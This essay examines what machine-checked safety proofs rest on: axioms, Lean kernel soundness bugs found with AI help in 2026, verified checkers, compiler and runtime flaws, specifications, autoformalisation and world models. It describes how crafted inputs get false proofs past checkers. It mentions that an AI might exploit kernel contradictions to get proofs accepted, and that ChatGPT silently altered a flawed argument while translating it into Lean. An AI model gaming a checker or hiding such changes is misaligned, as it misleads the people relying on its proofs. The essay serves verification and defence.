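A machine-checked proof of safety rests on its axioms, the kernel that checks it, and the software and hardware that run the kernel. It also rests on the specification and on a model of the world the system will act in. Gödel's second theorem limits only what we can prove about the axioms. Lean's kernel turned out to have several errors in 2026, but they were programming mistakes, and Lean's developers fixed them. Mistakes in the specification or the model are harder to find, because a proof assistant has nothing to check either one against.

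### The axioms

By the second incompleteness theorem, any proof that a proof assistant's logic is consistent has to use an assumption that the logic can't prove.

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), with a kernel of only about 400 lines. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) uses it to prove two theorems about its own logic. Each proof constructs a model, a collection of sets in which the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth. A contradiction can't be true in a model, so the logic doesn't prove one.

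The construction needs a set I that is larger than the logic's basic collection of objects. For every set S smaller than I, the set of all subsets of S must also be smaller than I.

- Without the axiom of infinity, the basic collection can be finite. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, so the set of whole numbers can serve as I. HOL proves that this set exists, and so proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
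- With the axiom of infinity, the basic collection is infinite, the set of its subsets is a larger infinity, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any set is larger than all of these, so Harrison added this as an axiom. ZFC proves that such a set exists, so anyone who accepts ZFC can accept Harrison's axiom.

Harrison called this significant but imperfect progress. The proofs were about a transcription of the kernel's code into logic, not the program that runs on the computer. Candle, a later clone of HOL Light, closes this gap. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports a proof that every fact exported by Candle's machine code is valid in higher-order logic. The proof uses HOL4 and assumes that a sufficiently strong set theory exists, which HOL4 can't prove without further axioms.

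Some projects rest on stronger assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) based their reflection principle on an assumption meant to match the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, the size of a set so large that ZFC's methods of constructing sets can't reach it from smaller sets. The sets that can be built below it form a model of ZFC, so ZFC can't prove that such a cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. The MetaRocq project, which verifies a checker for much of Rocq's logic in Rocq itself, takes as an axiom that computations in that logic always end, which implies that the logic is consistent.

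Lean's logic is also stronger than ZFC. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner on the family of logics that includes Lean's. Werner showed how to translate ZFC into such a logic, and how to translate a version of the logic into ZFC plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals.

Few safety proofs need this much strength. The proof that the valve setting stays between 0 and 100 uses only induction and could be written in PA. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept the proof, even if Lean checked it.

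### The kernel

A proof assistant contains a great deal of code that helps people and AI systems write proofs. None of this code has to be correct, because the kernel checks the finished proof. But if the kernel has a bug, it may accept a "proof" of a false statement.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number N if you keep replacing N with N/2 when it is even and with 3N + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file passed Lean's kernel, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

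The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. The auxiliary type omitted any part of the original definition that played no role in constructing the data, so the kernel never checked that part. An invalid expression there could lead to a contradiction. Lean rejects such expressions when they are written in its ordinary input language, so an attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

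An independent checker called nanoda, written in Rust, did check this part. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz file, because a different bug let the invalid expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

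This was one of several bugs that people found with AI that summer. The table gives the release date of each fix.

| Fixed | Found by | Mistake | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | a hostile program could trick a kernel running in the same process | not reported |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI | the kernel skipped part of a data type | an outdated version did, because of another bug |
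| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | an equality test gave answers that depended on earlier questions | no |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | the kernel misclassified some expressions instead of rejecting them | yes |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | a counter overflowed and corrupted the memory | no |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Hulin's bug gave attackers no new ability, because a hostile program in the same process already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that Kumar's bug did affect comparator.

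The equality bug listed in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows how small such a mistake can be. The kernel often tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it can miss an equality. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored equal expressions in groups, so once a, b and c were in one group, it also treated a and c as equal. This was correct, but it differed from the result the kernel would have reached before grouping them. A specially written input used the change to make the kernel build two incompatible rules for the same data type, and derived a contradiction from them.

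Only deliberately constructed input could trigger the three August bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) therefore says they matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who check only their own code. A proof written by an AI system counts as a proof from an untrusted source.

Harrison argued in 2006 that bugs in theorem provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, though the false Collatz disproof is one example. His argument was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, since a mathematician who stumbles on a contradiction will usually notice it. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may exploit the contradiction instead.

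None of these bugs follows from Gödel's theorems. The theorems are about what can be derived from the axioms, whereas the bugs made the kernel accept texts that were not derivations. Such bugs are also avoidable, because checking a proof is a decidable task. A program can do it without error, and programmers can repair one that doesn't.

### More checkers, or smaller kernels?

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames kernel bugs on the design of systems like Lean and Rocq, whose kernels have built-in rules for defining data types and recursive functions. Bugs in both systems have come from these rules. Isabelle and HOL Light instead construct such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. This takes more work, but a mistake in the construction can't make the kernel accept a contradiction.

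Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases in a postmortem. Selsam had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. The table shows a mixed record since then. Two checkers protect against a bug in one of them, but not against a bug they share or an attacker who finds a separate bug in each.

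Another approach is to verify the checker. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a checker written in Lean, so that one can prove theorems about it in Lean. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Its proof of consistency was still incomplete in August 2026 and didn't yet cover the data types involved in Kumar's bug. The same bug was in Lean4Lean, copied from the official kernel. De Moura writes that an attempt to finish the proof would have exposed the bug.

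By October 2026, Lean had a proof checker, con-leche, with a finished correctness proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that this set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

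The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through, but other kernels can recheck it. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, the kind people found in the official kernel that summer.

### The code and hardware beneath

Even a correct kernel depends on a compiler to turn it into machine code, a runtime to manage its memory, and a processor to run it. The memory bug in the table was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion, and the runtime could then free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of available memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction.

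The compiler can also introduce a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position is enormous, the function returns an empty text according to its definition in Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command accepts the result of compiled code as an axiom, so Lean accepted both results. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

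The error here came from a false axiom that the user had added, not from the kernel. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included the result of the compiled code. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI system should read that list.

The same problem affects verified programs when they run. Lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified, reads data using Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Because 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, it reserved only 23 bytes for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write past the end of this space. The proofs about lean-zip were correct, but they assumed that the runtime worked.

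One defence is to use several compilers. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so de Moura recommends checking important proofs with both programs. Candle's theorem goes further and covers the machine code itself, but not the processor, which can have design errors or faulty parts. Checking the proof again on a different kind of processor makes such a fault less likely to go unnoticed.

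### The specification

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses what somebody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which one might state as "for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ". That statement is false in Lean because the whole numbers there include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no correct kernel will accept a proof of it.

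Some statements are much longer. Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably make the statement false, and it would then have no proof.

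This kind of evidence doesn't carry over to safety. A specification that is accidentally too weak is easier to prove. For example, a program that leaves every file unchanged instead of compressing it would also satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, that decompression gives back the original file.

A specification can also leave out part of the program. Besides the runtime bug, tests of lean-zip showed that a small file could crash the program if the data size recorded in it was several exabytes. The code that reads this number never compared it with the file's real size. No theorem covered that code, so the crash did not contradict anything the agents had proved.

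### Translating words into Lean

AI systems now translate ordinary mathematical texts into Lean, a process called *autoformalisation*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, warn that a checked translation may be no evidence that the original text is correct. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a correct proof.

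They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. In one step, OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's version of this step. But it proves the main theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. They object to treating the Lean code as a check of the paper.

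They also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. Suppose a text defines k as the least whole number n for which some equation has no solution in whole numbers, then makes a trivial remark about k. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists. No such n exists for the equation x + y = n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean still accepts a translation of the text, because its function for "the least number such that" returns 0 if there is no such number.

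Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every equation with nine or more unknowns besides n, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. This holds even for an algorithm that can use a perfect solver for the halting problem. With the solver, the algorithm could determine whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, since a search for one either stops or runs forever. But if there is a solution for every n, the algorithm might check one n after another forever without reaching an answer. Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit.

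The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a translator that must decide for every text whether it makes sense. As with Rice's theorem, a translator that may answer "don't know" avoids the problem. In this example, the translator could also write "if there is such an n, then" in front of the remark. Lean can prove the resulting statement without finding out whether n exists, and the reader can see that the text assumes it does. Specification writers can also avoid definitions of this kind.

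The theorem is about whether the formal statement matches the text, so it also doesn't cast doubt on a statement that Lean has checked. For a safety proof, this match matters when engineers turn a requirement such as "the car must not endanger pedestrians" into a specification. Once they have agreed on the specification, the AI's proof doesn't need to follow anybody's written argument.

Current AI systems make serious mistakes when translating mathematics into formal language. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, which Hales lists as a milestone. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues report that Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined these statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the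 translations were faithful.

### The model of the world

OpenAI's theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations also shows that a proof about equations may not hold for the thing they describe. It constructs a solution in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing water before that happens, though the theorem is still true of the equations.

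Safety proofs have the same limitation. The earlier proof that a self-driving car can stop before it reaches a truck 50 metres ahead assumes that the car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. On an icy road it might manage only 2. At 20 metres per second, it would then need 20 × 20 / (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop, and would hit the truck. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the icy road, because the car couldn't brake as hard as the proof assumes.

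In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which makes this assumption explicit. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification if the model is right. Tegmark and Omohundro made a similar proposal in 2023. One goal of such proposals is to build DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

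Andrew Dickson replied that engineers have never had such guarantees for physical systems and shouldn't expect them soon. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification on the lander's software, but this covered only certain bugs in the code, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

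Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Even with a proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would have to find out whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

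One reply to Dickson was that he attacks a more ambitious goal than the proposals require. A machine can refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens without simulating the human body. Engineers can prove that its software checks sequences against the list correctly, and protect the hardware against tampering. This reply is right about the listed pathogens, but the proof doesn't cover new ones, for which Dickson thinks a simulation would be necessary.

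By late 2026, AI had made the proof-writing part of the proposal much easier, as in Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and its proof about con-leche. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but not to overcome the difficulties of modelling and specification in the near term. Neither of Claude's proofs needed a model of the physical world, so they don't show that he was wrong.

A model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Engineers can prove that the car is safe whenever it can slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second. This covers dry, wet and many icy roads, but the car then has to keep 100 metres behind the truck at this speed, or drive more slowly. If that is too cautious for a dry road, the car could measure its grip with a sensor and adjust the distance. The proof would then assume that the sensor works, which engineers can test more easily than they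 can predict the state of every road.
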